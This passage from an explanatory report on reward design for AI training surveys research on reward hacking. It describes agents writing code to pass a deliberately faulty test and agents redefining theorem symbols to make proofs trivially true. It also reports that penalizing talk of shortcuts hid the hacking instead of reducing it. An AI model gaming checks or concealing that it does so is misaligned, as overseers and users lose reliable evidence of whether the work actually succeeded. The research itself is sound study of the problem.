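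A stricter method avoids this by counting the judgment only after the answer has passed, as Liu and colleagues did with their length reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes one such method, Posterior-GRPO, which makes the preference reward depend on whether the code runs successfully. The survey recommends basing the reward on running the code whenever that takes few resources, and checking that any substitute tracks real success.

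*Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines training for correctness with training for resemblance to human work. A model that learns to repair code only by imitating programmers makes small, tidy repairs that often don't work. Training only on an automatic check produces more correct repairs but takes no account of how a person would have written them. The combined method kept the accuracy gained from the check while staying closer to the human examples.

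### Passing a test without solving the problem

A program that checks only results will also reward results obtained by cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or break its instructions by writing code designed to produce the answer the test required.

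Some agents worked alone and others in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each labeled as accepted or rejected. The rates below are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before anyone had submitted work | 33% |
| After seeing only teammates' honest work | 4% |
| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
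| After an AI reviewer had judged a teammate's cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The difference between the first two rows came from one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who weren't given it.

These figures don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because Vaid designed the problems so that no honest program could pass. The rates varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so how the models rank may depend on the setting.

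Vaid didn't train any models, but the GRPO formula can be used to work out what training on a faulty test could do. If agents cheat 7% of the time, a group of eight attempts has about a 44% chance of including at least one cheat. Training reinforces a cheat more strongly when fewer attempts in its group cheat. When exactly one attempt in eight is a cheat, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest attempt gets −0.38, including any that correctly reported the fault.

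Even the programs that verify mathematical proofs are only as reliable as the rules around them. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that could redefine a theorem's symbols so that it became trivially true. Penalizing a model for discussing its shortcuts doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In a small training run, this reduced hacking-related wording by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

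### Code that passes but isn't accepted

Work can also pass its tests honestly and still not be good enough to use. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, gives AI agents real problems from open-source projects and runs unit tests on their fixes. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 fixes by AI agents without being told who or what had written them.

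Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke different parts of the software or didn't solve the original problem.

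The agents had only one attempt, while a human programmer could revise a fix after criticism. The newest models in the study were from 2025, and current ones may do better. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, so the gap may not reflect a limit on what the models can do. It does show that rewarding a model only for passing tests does not train it to write code that other people can maintain.

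Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so a different but valid solution may fail. METR found this to be rare in its sample. Only 1 of 27 problems had a fix that failed the tests but was approved by maintainers.

One response has been to bring judgment back into the score. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test that Artificial Analysis runs, grades agents on whether a maintainer would accept their change. This is closer to what a project needs, but it loses some of the objectivity that made automatic tests attractive. Maintainers are at least well-informed judges, because they can read the code and know what the project requires.

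### Requests that have no check

Many requests to an assistant have no correct answer that a program could check the response against. If someone asks whether to leave their job, a program can check the notice period the assistant quotes, but not whether leaving is a good idea. If someone is grieving, there may be no fact to check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore treats RLVR as an addition to RLHF and describes RLHF as still necessary for tasks that are subjective or depend on context. Developers can extend checking somewhat with checklists written for each task or with simulated consequences, but both still depend on someone's judgment or a model's predictions.

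Rewarding only what a program can check loses more value when the rest matters more. In the earlier effort example, where outcome matters four times as much as manner, a reward based only on outcome produces 97% of the greatest possible value, and one based only on manner produces about 24%. For a customer waiting for a refund, ignoring manner is a much smaller mistake than ignoring the outcome.

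For someone who mainly wants comfort, the weights might be reversed. Rewarding only the outcome would then lose about three quarters of the possible value, and the checking program would still report a perfect result.
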